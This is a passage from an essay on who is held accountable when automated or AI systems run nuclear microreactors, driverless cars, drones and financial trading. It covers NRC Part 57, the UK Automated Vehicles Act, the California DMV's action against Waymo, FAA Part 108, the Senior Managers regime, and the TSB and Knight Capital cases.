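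At an operator-independent plant, the fuel, the cooling and the shape of the core perform the safety role that the operator has at an existing plant, so it is fair to ask why the law still requires a person in charge.

Part of the answer is that the Act, which Congress has not changed, requires the NRC to license anyone who manipulates the controls, however small the reactor. A general licence meets that requirement with very little paperwork. But the company would also have to train these operators to decide whether equipment is fit for service, oversee maintenance, keep radioactive releases within limits and notify local, state, tribal and federal authorities when something happens. A plant can breach its licence without any danger of a large release, and someone has to notice and report the breach.

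The test for operator independence is whether the dose stays within 1 rem if nobody acts. It does not cover whether someone could push the dose above 1 rem by doing the wrong thing. The NRC considers such errors elsewhere in the proposal, where it requires good control-room design wherever a credible operator or maintenance error could break the limit, but not when deciding who needs an individual licence. In principle, then, a plant could be safe when left alone but unsafe if operated wrongly, and still have operators whom the regulator has never examined. The entry requirements make this unlikely, because every Part 57 plant has to stay within 1 rem in its accident analysis, and a careful analyst would include operator errors among the accidents.

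The distinction matters more for software than for people, because a microreactor's operator may go for long periods without touching the controls, while a control program adjusts them all day. Passive cooling is a good defence against a controller that stops working, but a less certain one against a controller that keeps running and sends bad commands, unless the designers have checked the worst commands it could send.

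The licence also gives the regulator someone to discipline. The NRC could suspend an operator's general licence for breaking its terms or for any conduct it considers a hazard to safe operation, and wilful violation of most of the operator rules would be a crime. These penalties suit an operator who disables an alarm or comes to work drunk, but not one who was watching four reactors from another state when a program on one of them made a poor decision. In Hart's terms, that operator has a role responsibility but hardly any causal responsibility, and blaming them for a release would turn them into a moral crumple zone.

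The company is accountable for much more than its operators are. It holds the operating licence, trains and examines the operators, writes the staffing plan, and must make sure the plant never comes to rely on operator action. If it modified the plant so that somebody had to open a valve within ten minutes, it would break this last duty even if the operators always opened the valve in time.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's tracing condition requires somebody to understand the control software, but the proposal is vaguer about who that would be. The NRC's list of required skills includes reading plant data, judging emergencies and starting a shutdown, but not knowing how a control program chooses its actions. The proposal requires a company to analyse the job before designing the training, and the company might add that skill after the analysis.

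The licence requirement applies to individuals, so the program would not need a licence. The NRC would review it in the plant's safety analysis report, which the company has to keep up to date. With each update, an authorised officer must certify that the report accurately presents the changes. That officer may be the nearest thing in the scheme to a named person accountable for the software. The company could make some changes without asking the NRC first, if they pass the tests in an existing rule, section 50.59. Retraining a learned controller might be one of them, but this is unsettled, as it is under the EU AI Act.

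### When the controller learns

A reactor can run itself without any AI. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission distinguish automation from autonomy. An automated system follows prewritten rules, as a reactor's protection system does when it shuts the plant down at a fixed limit. An autonomous system can respond to situations that nobody programmed it for or anticipated. An operator-independent plant may need only automation.

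Their paper sorts uses of AI by how much harm a failure could do and how much the system does without people. It is neither a regulation nor formal guidance, and approval by one of the three countries does not bind the others.

| | People can check the output before anyone acts on it | The AI acts, with little or no time for a check |
|---|---|---|
| Failure would have little or no effect on safety | The most freedom to use AI | Less time to correct faults, so the company has to keep the model up to date |
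| Failure could seriously affect safety | Needs a robust check, because a hidden error could do harm; an example is a tool that helps to design safety systems | The AI has to work, or a more robust system has to contain its failure; an example is AI that optimises control and protection |

A learned controller at an operator-independent plant may not belong in the top right of the table, even though the design should limit the harm whatever the controller does. The three regulators warn that an AI system can affect safety indirectly. In their example, an AI system studies maintenance records for a reactor's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, and each trip can also shut down the reactor. The safety systems therefore have to act more often than their designers intended, which increases the danger, as with the chemical plant's trip.

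The regulators' most important technical point is that, as of 2024, there was no method for calculating how likely an AI component is to fail. Nuclear engineers normally base a safety argument on the failure rates of parts such as pumps and relays, which an analyst can combine to estimate the risk of an accident. Without a failure rate for the AI, the analyst has to show that the plant stays safe even if the AI takes the worst possible action. According to the paper, testing alone cannot make up for the missing rate.

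That is why the regulators emphasize boundaries. A conventional system can limit what goes into the AI and what comes out. If every output within the limits is safe, the company has to trust only the limits, not the AI. Boundaries also reduce what people and alarms have to monitor. The integrator in the chemical plant was right to set a minimum cooling flow, but set it too low. The regulators also advise companies to use the simplest technology that will do the job, to divide AI into small modules so that engineers can trace a fault to its source, and to keep checking a system in service in case plant conditions drift away from its training data.

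They see possible benefits in AI as well as risks. A robot that handles radioactive material inside a sealed box could spare workers a dose of radiation, which may justify accepting the small chance that it damages the box. But they think some failures would be so serious that a company would find it very hard to justify using AI at all.

The three regulators do not settle who is responsible when a machine makes decisions. They write that a human "may or may not be responsible for the behaviour of the machine", and that this could have profound effects on how they license reactor operators. They ask companies to write down which tasks belong to the AI and which to people, whether people can intervene, how control passes from one to the other, and when an operator who has taken over may hand control back. Operators today can memorise the logic circuits of their plant and usually notice when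 one misbehaves. Because nobody can memorise a neural network, the regulators suggest alarms that show when the AI is uncertain, and training in how it fails.

The company that holds the licence remains legally responsible for showing that the risks are under control. In 2024, no specific standard existed for AI advisers in nuclear control rooms. If the company wanted to use such an adviser, regulators would expect it to find the nearest existing standards, identify their gaps, and cover those gaps with other safeguards. A supplier could help, but the company would have to defend the result.

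The staffing plan required by Part 57 would give the NRC a convenient place to enforce some of this. The plan has to show who will cover operations, maintenance, radiation protection, chemistry, firefighting, engineering, security and emergency response. The list omits monitoring a learned controller for drift. That job would fit under engineering, but a company could submit a complete plan without assigning it to anyone, which is how the chemical plant ended up without a test on hot batches.

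## Who answers for a car or drone with no human driver?

US nuclear rules keep a licensed person in charge even of a reactor that may not need an operator. On the road, the licensed person has long been the driver, who pays the fines and can go to prison for a fatal crash. When a car has no driver, the police have nobody to charge. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a car that had made an illegal U-turn and found the driver's seat empty. The car belonged to Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The officers could not write a ticket because California traffic citations had to go to a licensed person, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026).

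Lawmakers have begun to give most of the driver's duties to companies. They differ on which duties stay with a person and what that person must be able to do.

### A company in the driver's place

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets out a detailed scheme for Britain, most of which has not yet been put into practice. A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally in the places and conditions its makers intend it for. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the vehicle and nobody is monitoring it or the road in order to step in immediately. Even a system that steers well fails the test if a driver must watch it, and that driver remains responsible. A vehicle travels "legally" if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. The government must write its safety principles so that authorised vehicles are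 at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

The transport secretary can authorise vehicles that pass. Each one must have an *authorised self-driving entity* at all times, which is likely to be the vehicle's manufacturer or software developer. This company has general responsibility for making sure the vehicle keeps passing the test. It must be of good repute, financially sound and competent, and its name goes on a public register.

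Many offences assume a driver with a mind, so Parliament also had to define when a car breaks the law. Under the Act, a vehicle commits a traffic infraction if it does something that would be an offence with a person in control, assuming nothing can be proved about that person's state of mind. For example, running a red light is an infraction whatever the software was doing at the time.

The government can then order the company to change the vehicle's behaviour, compensate other road users or pay a penalty, which regulations may link to turnover. The transport secretary can also suspend or withdraw the authorisation after a single infraction. The Act's sanctions against the company for the driving itself are civil, and its criminal penalties are for other conduct, mainly misleading the regulator.

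### The person in the driving seat

Some cars will drive themselves only on certain roads and will need somebody to take over elsewhere. The Act calls this person the *user-in-charge*: someone in the vehicle who is in a position to control it, but is not doing so, while the self-driving feature is on. A user-in-charge does not commit an offence that arises from the way the vehicle is driven, so if the car speeds, the government pursues the company.

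The immunity is limited. The law treats the user-in-charge as the driver for other purposes, so they can still be prosecuted for being drunk or unlicensed. They also remain liable for unpaid tolls, leaving the car illegally parked, and tampering with the equipment to make the car drive itself where it isn't authorised to. A new offence covers setting off in self-driving mode when the vehicle is obviously in a dangerous state, for instance with a smashed sensor.

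The handover depends on a *transition demand*, a signal telling the user to take control by the end of a set period. Where the regulations require a car to be able to issue one, the government must, as far as reasonably practicable, make sure of the following:

- anyone who might legally be in charge, including a disabled person, can perceive the signal
- the period is long enough for that person to prepare and take over
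- the car keeps driving safely and legally in the meantime
- the car gives another alert when the period ends
- the car copes safely if nobody responds

The immunity ends when the period ends. If the user sleeps through the demand and the car stops in a live motorway lane, the user may be liable for where it stopped, unless it stopped because it failed to handle the lack of response as the rules require. The Act also protects someone who takes the wheel two seconds before a collision caused by the car's earlier driving, unless their own driving falls below the standard reasonably expected of a careful driver in that position.

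These details make it harder to turn the user into a moral crumple zone, but a user who claims the immunity in court has to prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. Much of the evidence will come from the car's data, which the company may hold. Insurers have the same problem. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists access to vehicle data among the most significant issues the regulations have yet to settle.

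### Journeys with nobody in charge

A robotaxi has passengers but no user-in-charge. For these journeys the Act provides for a licensed operator, with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. If a robotaxi stalls on a level crossing, the self-driving entity would have to account for why the software stopped there, and the operator would have to account for how long it took to notice and what it did next. One company could hold both roles.

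Where two companies are involved, each has an incentive to blame the other. The Act limits this by letting the self-driving entity avoid civil sanctions only if the operator's failure to meet its own requirements wholly caused the infraction. If both contributed, the entity can still be sanctioned.

Running a vehicle on the road with no driver and no licensed oversight is a crime, punishable by up to life imprisonment if the vehicle kills someone. The accused has a defence if they did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that the journey lacked a driver or the required oversight.

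### Answering for the safety information

The government will get much of its information about these vehicles from the companies. A company commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading information relevant to safety, or fails to provide safety information that the rules require. Information is relevant if it would affect a reasonable observer's view of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. The company has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. The maximum sentence for an individual is five years in prison.

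The maximum prison sentence for leaving out safety information rises to 14 years if someone dies or is seriously injured in the kind of accident that the information would have warned about. If a company's application omits a test report on cars that fail to detect cyclists at dusk, and one of its cars then kills a cyclist at dusk, that could be the aggravated offence. A death caused by a brake failure would not be, because the report would not have revealed that risk. The company would also have a defence if it had since handed over the report, so that the omission no longer significantly affected the risk.

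Because a company cannot be imprisoned, the Act makes individuals liable in two ways. Regulations may require each company to name a *nominated individual* who consents to be responsible for its information. If the company commits an information offence, the nominated individual commits it too, unless they prove that they personally took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. The company's precautions do not count in their favour. A senior manager who was not nominated is guilty only if they consented to the offence or connived in it.

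Both provisions concern information, so a nominated individual who accurately reports that a car drives badly commits no offence under them, although the company may lose its authorisation.

### What Britain has still to write

Almost none of this was in operation in late 2026. The transport secretary cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament approve a statement of safety principles. A consultation on ten draft principles closed on 9 September 2026. The drafts include obeying traffic law, behaving predictably and interacting safely with the emergency services. The government also considered explainability but decided it did not need its own principle, according to Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles*.

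Ministers have moved faster on advertising. *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles* (Department for Transport, July 2026) announced regulations reserving words such as "self-driving" and "driverless" for authorised or listed vehicles, to stop drivers from believing that an assistance system needs no supervision. But in late September the insurance industry was still waiting for a consultation on the wider rules, and Mondaq gave 2027 as the earliest date for broad deployment. The government has yet to finish the regulations that will determine the size of the penalties, the terms of an operator's licence and whether every company must nominate an individual.

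### Germany's technical supervisor

In 2021 Germany amended its Road Traffic Act to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. Each vehicle needs a *technical supervisor*, who must be a human being, not a company. The supervisor can remotely switch off the driving system and approve manoeuvres, but does not steer and need not watch the vehicle constantly.

If a delivery van blocks a lane and the car could pass only by crossing a solid line, the car first brings itself to a safe state. It then proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The supervisor approves the manoeuvre if the data are good enough and nobody would be in danger. The car must also reject any manoeuvre from the supervisor that would endanger people. The supervisor must switch off the system without delay when it signals the need, act on the system's reports about its condition, and contact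 the passengers when the car has stopped itself.

The supervisor therefore answers for a few decisions that they actually make and have the information to make. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs the fleet, must maintain it and make sure someone does the supervisor's job. The weak point is that the supervisor mostly depends on the car to signal for help, and a car that mistakes a closed road for an open one detects no problem.

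### California's notices

Waymo's cars have driven into closed roads in California. Since 1 July 2026, the state Department of Motor Vehicles' *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* rules have allowed a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The notice in effect goes to the manufacturer, a term that includes a company such as Waymo that fits its driving system to another maker's cars.

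After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car with its registration papers or hands it to a company representative who comes to the scene. The company must then send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marked the driving as dangerous. So the DMV may first learn of a violation from the company that committed it. The department can then request video, sensor data and the steering and braking commands the system issued.

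News reports call the notice a ticket, but neither the regulation nor the California Legislature's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, which defines the notice, sets a fine. Under the statute, a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer may contest it. The department's main power is over the company's permit, which it can suspend or restrict by reducing the fleet's size, hours or area, or by requiring a person in the car.

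California also requires the company to staff an emergency line whenever its cars are on the road. Staff who know what a car is doing must answer within 30 seconds and be able to immobilise the car, let a firefighter move it, or make it move as directed. Within two minutes of an emergency message, the company must tell its fleet to leave or avoid an area. It must also stop a privately owned car from driving itself until the owner installs available safety and legal updates.

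On 11 November 2026 the California DMV used its power over Waymo's permit to bar the company's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, as reported in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Three of the cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The restriction stays until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Waymo pointed out that the Highway 101 incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and said it was limiting its freeway service in other markets too.

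| Who answers | What they must be able to do | What they risk |
|---|---|---|
| UK self-driving entity (company) | Keep the vehicle safe and legal enough to pass the test | Civil penalties, loss of authorisation, prosecution over safety information |
| UK licensed operator (company) | Detect and respond to problems during a journey | Civil penalties, loss of licence, prosecution over safety information |
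| UK user-in-charge (person in the car) | Take control by the end of the transition period | Prosecution as a driver once the period ends |
| German technical supervisor (person elsewhere) | Judge proposed manoeuvres and switch off the system | Liability for their own mistakes |
| California manufacturer (company) | Reach, stop or move a car and clear an area on request | Limits on its permit, or loss of it |

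### The pilot in command

Aviation has relied on one accountable individual even more than road traffic has. Section 91.3 of the US aviation regulations makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the aircraft's operation and the "final authority" on it. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break the flight rules as far as necessary, but must explain the deviation in writing if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks. Pilots can refuse an air traffic control instruction they think is dangerous, so they have only a partial excuse for following a bad one.

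The FAA carried this idea over to small commercial drones. Under Part 107 of its regulations, every flight has a certified remote pilot in command, who normally has to keep the drone in sight and may fly only one at a time. A company that wants to deliver thousands of parcels a day would need many pilots or a waiver.

### Part 108 and the operating company

In August 2025 the FAA and the Transportation Security Administration proposed Part 108, rules for routine drone flights beyond the operator's line of sight. Ray (2026), in *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule*, contrasts the proposal with the case-by-case exemptions that had restricted such flights.

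The proposal would make the operating company responsible for its flights. The company would hold a permit, or a certificate for larger or riskier operations, and would name an operations supervisor to be in charge of overall safety and security. Flight coordinators would monitor individual flights and intervene when necessary. Neither role would require a pilot's certificate, since the drones would largely fly themselves. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's proposal for microreactors is more cautious here, because it would still license each operator.

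The proposal would also give drones the right of way over crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position, except near airports, in busy airspace and over the most densely populated areas. The pilot of a small plane that does not broadcast, who has final authority over it, would have to avoid an aircraft that has no pilot. If the two collided, investigators would know whom to ask about the plane, but for the drone they would have to consider a company, a coordinator who may have been watching several drones, and perhaps an outside firm that supplied the tracking data. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the US Government Accountability Office has found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

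The FAA had not issued a final rule by 3 December 2026. The White House office that reviews regulations had held the draft since 10 July, and Congress had set a deadline of 7 December. Pete Meachum, the Department of Transportation's chief of staff, said at an industry event that what is already public is "very much what's coming", according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*. He said the delay was partly to avoid tying companies to today's technology. The duties of supervisors and coordinators could still change.

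### Air taxis

Electric air taxis make responsibility harder to assign. Companies such as Joby and Archer plan to start with a pilot on board, so section 91.3 applies to their aircraft as it does to any other. Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary, is developing a pilotless air taxi overseen by people on the ground. The proposed Part 108 would not settle who is in command of it, because the rule covers only aircraft weighing up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg) when loaded, and a taxi with several seats weighs much more.

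The FAA could call the supervisor on the ground the pilot in command. This works if each supervisor looks after one aircraft and can change its course. If one person looks after several, they would have final authority over flights they are not watching closely, and two emergencies at once would leave one aircraft without a pilot. The agency could instead make the company responsible, as in Part 108. But somebody still has to use the pilot's emergency power to break the rules, for instance to land on a closed road, and a company cannot make that choice in ten seconds unless it has already delegated it to an employee or the software.

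Stopping is also a less useful fallback for an aircraft than for a car. British and German law can require a car to bring itself to a safe state when nobody responds, and a stopped car is often fairly safe. An aircraft has to find somewhere to land first, and its passengers cannot take over.

### Does anyone still have a reason to take care?

Critics can object that these schemes remove a personal incentive to drive safely. A driver who looks at a phone may lose their licence, go to prison or die in a crash. A user-in-charge has immunity for the driving, and the software engineers are not in the car. If the company pays, its shareholders bear the cost, and managers may come to treat violations as a business expense.

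Fines can give a company little incentive to fix its software. Suppose a fix costs $2 million and would prevent 1,000 minor violations a year, each carrying a $300 fine. The fix would save $300,000 a year in fines, so it would take nearly seven years to pay for itself. Phil Koopman, a researcher on automated-vehicle safety, says in Speedway Media's *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?* (2026) that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a large technology company. He sees more value in the record of violations, which would let the DMV act on a pattern.

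Defenders of the schemes reply that the company is the only party able to fix the problem. Punishing a passenger for an illegal U-turn would not change how the car drives. The company can change how every car in its fleet drives, whereas a human driver who learns from a mistake improves only their own driving. It also collects data from all its cars, so it can see patterns that no single driver could notice. The DMV's spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, told the Los Angeles Times that notices go to the manufacturer because it is "the entity responsible for correcting the behavior".

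The reply is right about who has the power to act, but Waymo's record shows that this power is not enough. The company recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June 2026 after its software repeatedly failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones. According to the DMV, the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrective measures that followed similar incidents in May. Waymo had the data, controlled the design and had strong commercial reasons to get it right. The failure calls for a regulator that can take cars off the road, and California had one. The threat of losing access to every freeway in the state gives a company a much stronger incentive to prevent such failures than a $300 fine does.

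Inside the company, what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call an active responsibility gap can open if nobody regards preventing harm as their own job. California requires whoever completes a plan or report for a permit application to sign it under penalty of perjury, and Britain's nominated individual can go to prison over false safety information. These penalties concern what people tell the regulator, so an engineer who approves a software release too early, or an executive who sets an unrealistic launch date, faces them only if they also help to mislead the government.

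## What does naming a senior manager achieve?

A penalty on a company may never affect the executive whose decision caused the problem. British financial regulators have tried to address this since 2016 through the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which requires firms to tell them in advance which executive is accountable for each part of the business. Two regulators enforce the regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms treat their customers and the markets.

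The regime is a product of the 2008 financial crisis. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that senior bankers had avoided responsibility by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Parliament then required them to write down who was in charge of what before anything went wrong.

### A name for every part of the business

A senior manager holds one of a set list of roles, such as chief executive, chief risk officer or head of operations. The regulator must approve most of these people before they start. Each has a *statement of responsibilities*, which the firm sends to the regulator and updates when the job changes.

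The regulators also list *prescribed responsibilities*, such as the firm's defences against financial crime, and the firm must give each one to a senior manager. Larger firms must also ensure that a senior manager has overall responsibility for every activity the list leaves out. In the York group's diagram of the chemical plant, nobody had the job of testing the controller on hot batches. A large bank that follows these rules shouldn't have a gap like that, at least on paper.

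There is no separate senior manager role for AI. Responsibility for a learned model goes to the manager in charge of technology, risk or the business that uses the model, and sometimes to all three.

### When a regulator can punish the person

The regulators have two main ways to reach a senior manager. One is a conduct rule, Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2, which obliges managers to take reasonable steps to make sure that their part of the firm complies with regulation. The other is a statutory *duty of responsibility*. Under this duty the regulator has to prove that:

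- the firm broke a regulatory requirement
- the manager was responsible at the time for managing the activity in which it happened
- the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it

Parliament originally put the burden of proof on the manager, but changed the law before that version took effect. Britain's law on automated vehicles is harsher in this respect, because it requires a nominated individual to prove that they took precautions.

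Harm alone does not make a senior manager liable. A regulator also has to consider what the manager knew or should have known, and whether they delegated to competent people and checked their work. Penalties include fines and bans from the industry. Separately, a senior manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail can go to prison for up to seven years.

### Trading programs and models

The regime specifically covers algorithmic trading, in which software decides when and how to place orders. In a 2018 supervisory statement, the PRA told firms that their boards should approve how they govern trading algorithms, and that a named senior manager should be responsible for that governance. Firms must also test algorithms before using them, cap the orders they can send, and be able to cancel every outstanding order at once. The certification half of the regime covers people below senior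 managers, including the staff who approve an algorithm for use. The firm must certify every year that these people are fit for their jobs.

Another PRA statement, SS1/23, covers models in general. It took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. It defines a model broadly, as a quantitative method that turns input data into an output, so a neural network that scores mortgage applicants counts. Banks have to list their models and sort them into tiers by importance and complexity. Higher-tier models get more scrutiny from people who did not build them. A bank must also give one senior manager overall responsibility for this framework.

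The named senior manager answers for the framework, not for each output. If a pricing model starts to undercharge risky borrowers, the chief risk officer may have to show that somebody independent validated it, while the head of mortgages has to explain why the business kept using it. Giving a rejected applicant the reasons for a refusal is a separate duty. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that the statement pre-dates the widespread use of generative AI and does not address all of the risks explicitly. A bank that rents a language model often can't see how the supplier trained it, so the bank's validators have less to examine.

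### TSB's chief information officer

The best-documented case of an individual being sanctioned over a technology failure comes from TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, and did not involve AI. TSB had been renting its computer systems from its former parent, Lloyds. Its new Spanish owner, Sabadell, wanted to move it to a platform that Sabadell's IT subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run. Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, held the senior manager role for IT. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), he was responsible for designing and managing the migration and for the relationship with SABIS. The bank's risk register listed him as the owner of the risk that the move would disrupt its services.

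TSB switched IT systems on the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data transferred intact, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, as did technology in the branches. The problems affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and lasted until December. The bank paid £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings* (2023).

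The PRA fined Abarca for trusting a letter from SABIS, not for the faults in configuration, capacity and coding that were most of the direct causes. About two weeks before the move, SABIS wrote that it was confident the platform was ready. Some tests were still unfinished, and SABIS was relying on confirmations from its own suppliers, which contained caveats. The PRA considered these confirmations partly statements of "good intention or expectation" rather than of fact. Abarca told the board in a single paragraph that SABIS was ready and that he was satisfied with its confirmation, and the board's papers did not include the letter. He had not checked whether SABIS had critically examined its suppliers' assurances, or made sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after earlier, smaller launches ran into problems.

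The PRA worked out the fine from his pay:

15% × £777,357 ≈ £116,600

A 30% discount for settling early reduced the fine to £81,620, or about five and a half weeks' income. The PRA did not find that he had acted dishonestly, deliberately or recklessly. Four months earlier, the PRA and the FCA had together fined the bank £48.65 million.

This was a sanction for poor governance, and a similar case could arise with a learned model. If the platform were a fraud-detection model and the letter were a vendor's benchmark scores, the executive would face much the same question about what they did to find out whether the assurance was true.

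The case also shows that naming an owner gives that person a reason to look for problems, but not necessarily the information or scepticism needed to find them. Abarca's name was on the risk register for the thing that went wrong, and the bank still went ahead. The PRA acknowledged that he had been instrumental in postponing the move once already, so he was hardly indifferent to the danger.

It is hard to tell how much the threat of sanction changes behaviour. In a PRA evaluation in 2020, about 95% of the firms surveyed reported a positive effect on individual conduct, although firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator so. The FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022, according to Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*, but an open investigation is not a finding of misconduct. The law firm also noted that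 the PRA had faulted Abarca for his own assurance to the board, which left open whether a regulator would sanction a manager for failings by more junior staff.

### Knight Capital

On the morning of 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost about $460 million in roughly 45 minutes. Its order router, the program that splits customers' orders and sends the pieces to exchanges, had a known defect. According to CLMR's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*, certain orders eligible for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange triggered the defect. The router could then no longer detect when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. While processing 212 customer orders, it sent four million orders into the market, nearly 1,500 a second, according to City AM's *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013).

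The router was following fixed rules. Knight's technicians had failed to copy new code to one of its eight servers, where a long-unused function started running again. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned the error. The emails were not designed as alerts, but Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013) reports that the regulator considered them a chance to fix the problem.

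That regulator, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), charged Knight under its 2010 market access rule. The rule requires brokers with direct market access to keep controls that stop erroneous orders and orders above preset credit and capital limits. It also requires each broker's chief executive to certify every year that these controls comply. The SEC (2013) found that Knight's safeguards were inadequate and that the firm had not properly reviewed whether its controls worked. Knight paid $12 million to settle, was censured and ordered to stop the violations, and had to hire an independent consultant.

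The rule required an executive's signature, and Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate. But it certified that Knight had processes for complying with the rule, not that its controls complied, and nobody at the firm had noticed the error. The SEC treated this as another failing by the firm and charged no individual. The firm's penalty was less than 3% of what it had already lost.

| | TSB | Knight Capital |
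|---|---|---|
| What the software did | Failed under live use after a migration | Sent millions of unintended orders |
| Who was sanctioned | The chief information officer and the bank | The firm only |
| For what | Accepting a supplier's assurance without enough challenge; poor management of outsourcing | Inadequate limits on orders and weak reviews of its controls |
| Penalty | £81,620 for the individual; £48.65 million for the bank | $12 million |

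Knight suffered more from the market's reaction than from the SEC's penalty. Its shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, and it merged with Getco, a rival that had helped to rescue it. A larger fine would probably not have prevented the failure, because a firm that can lose everything in 45 minutes already has plenty of reason to be careful. A preset limit on Knight's total exposure, placed between the router and the exchanges, would probably have stopped the failure within minutes.

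### What managers must understand about AI

British regulators have not written an AI rulebook for finance. By October 2026, 86% of firms were using AI, according to a survey by the FCA and the Bank of England reported in The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). In January 2026 members of Parliament complained that the authorities were taking a "wait and see" approach. The Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance a senior manager needs about AI before harm occurs. The Treasury, the Bank and the FCA rejected the label in their replies and insisted that existing rules already apply to AI, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI "wait and see" criticism* (2026).

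The FCA agreed to publish examples, and its *AI in financial services* (2026), issued on 19 October, contains 20 short case studies of good and poor practice. It creates no new requirements. The FCA does not expect senior managers to master the technical detail of a model, but they need to understand it well enough to oversee its use in their own area and to challenge it, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). The FCA also considers it good practice for a manager to own the risks from the design stage onwards.

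Its criticisms are mostly about timing and paperwork. Some firms had started using AI tools before deciding who was in charge of them. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* recounts that when risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate a problem or dispute a decision, and adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability. Other firms had no formal process for testing and approving a use of AI. The guidance also encourages firms to keep an inventory of their AI agents and to seek notice from their suppliers when a model changes. TSB's trouble with SABIS suggests why such notice matters.

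In November the FCA reminded firms that the business and its senior managers remain responsible for meeting their obligations when using agentic AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). The FCA is also planning a framework with industry, other regulators and AI laboratories that would cover an agent's identity and how much authority a person can delegate to it.

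David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the FCA's findings shed little light on what it expects. His criticism is reasonable, because "enough understanding to challenge" rules out ignorance as an excuse but doesn't specify which tests a manager should demand or what result should make them say no. In the TSB case, the PRA could compare Abarca's conduct with what a competent chief information officer does in a migration, because banks have been moving computer systems for decades. There is no comparable body of experience for an agent that negotiates with other agents.

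### Why not a person in every loop?

One way to reassure a regulator is to have an employee approve whatever the AI proposes, but officials have grown wary of this. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, thought keeping overall accountability was more important than this kind of approval.

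The clearest argument for naming a senior manager is speed. Knight Capital's system sent 1,500 orders a second, too fast for anyone to approve them individually. A reviewer spending ten seconds on each would have needed more than a year of nonstop work. So the person who mattered was whoever could have insisted on a limit beforehand.

A slower system leaves time for review, but the review may achieve little. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) summarises the FCA's view that manual checks can create a false sense of comfort while the faults in a model or its governance remain, and can turn into box-ticking. Experiments on human oversight give this worry some support. If reviewers repeatedly have to correct a model, the FCA wants the firm to consider whether to change the model or how it uses it.

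Naming a senior manager is also fairer than blaming a clerk who approves 300 AI-drafted decisions a day. The clerk is an obvious moral crumple zone, while the manager can slow the work down, hire more reviewers or withdraw the model. Human review is still useful, since it may be the best control available for a large or irreversible payment. But the manager should have to justify the choice of control, and saying that a human checks the decisions is not enough.

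This will matter more as firms give software more freedom. The Mills Review, which the FCA commissioned and published in July 2026, sets out five levels of AI autonomy, from a tool that helps on request to a system that carries out approved actions while a person watches. It projects that firms could move well along this scale by 2030, according to Mondaq's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts A Course For AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*. The Senior Managers Regime will stay as it is, but lawyers expect the FCA to clarify how it applies to autonomous systems.

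### The Australian version

Australia has a similar scheme with different penalties. Its Financial Accountability Regime took effect for banks in March 2024 and for insurers and pension funds a year later. Firms register their "accountable persons" with the regulators, and the responsibilities they must assign include managing information technology. Accountable persons must act with care and take reasonable steps to prevent serious breaches, which is close to the British test.

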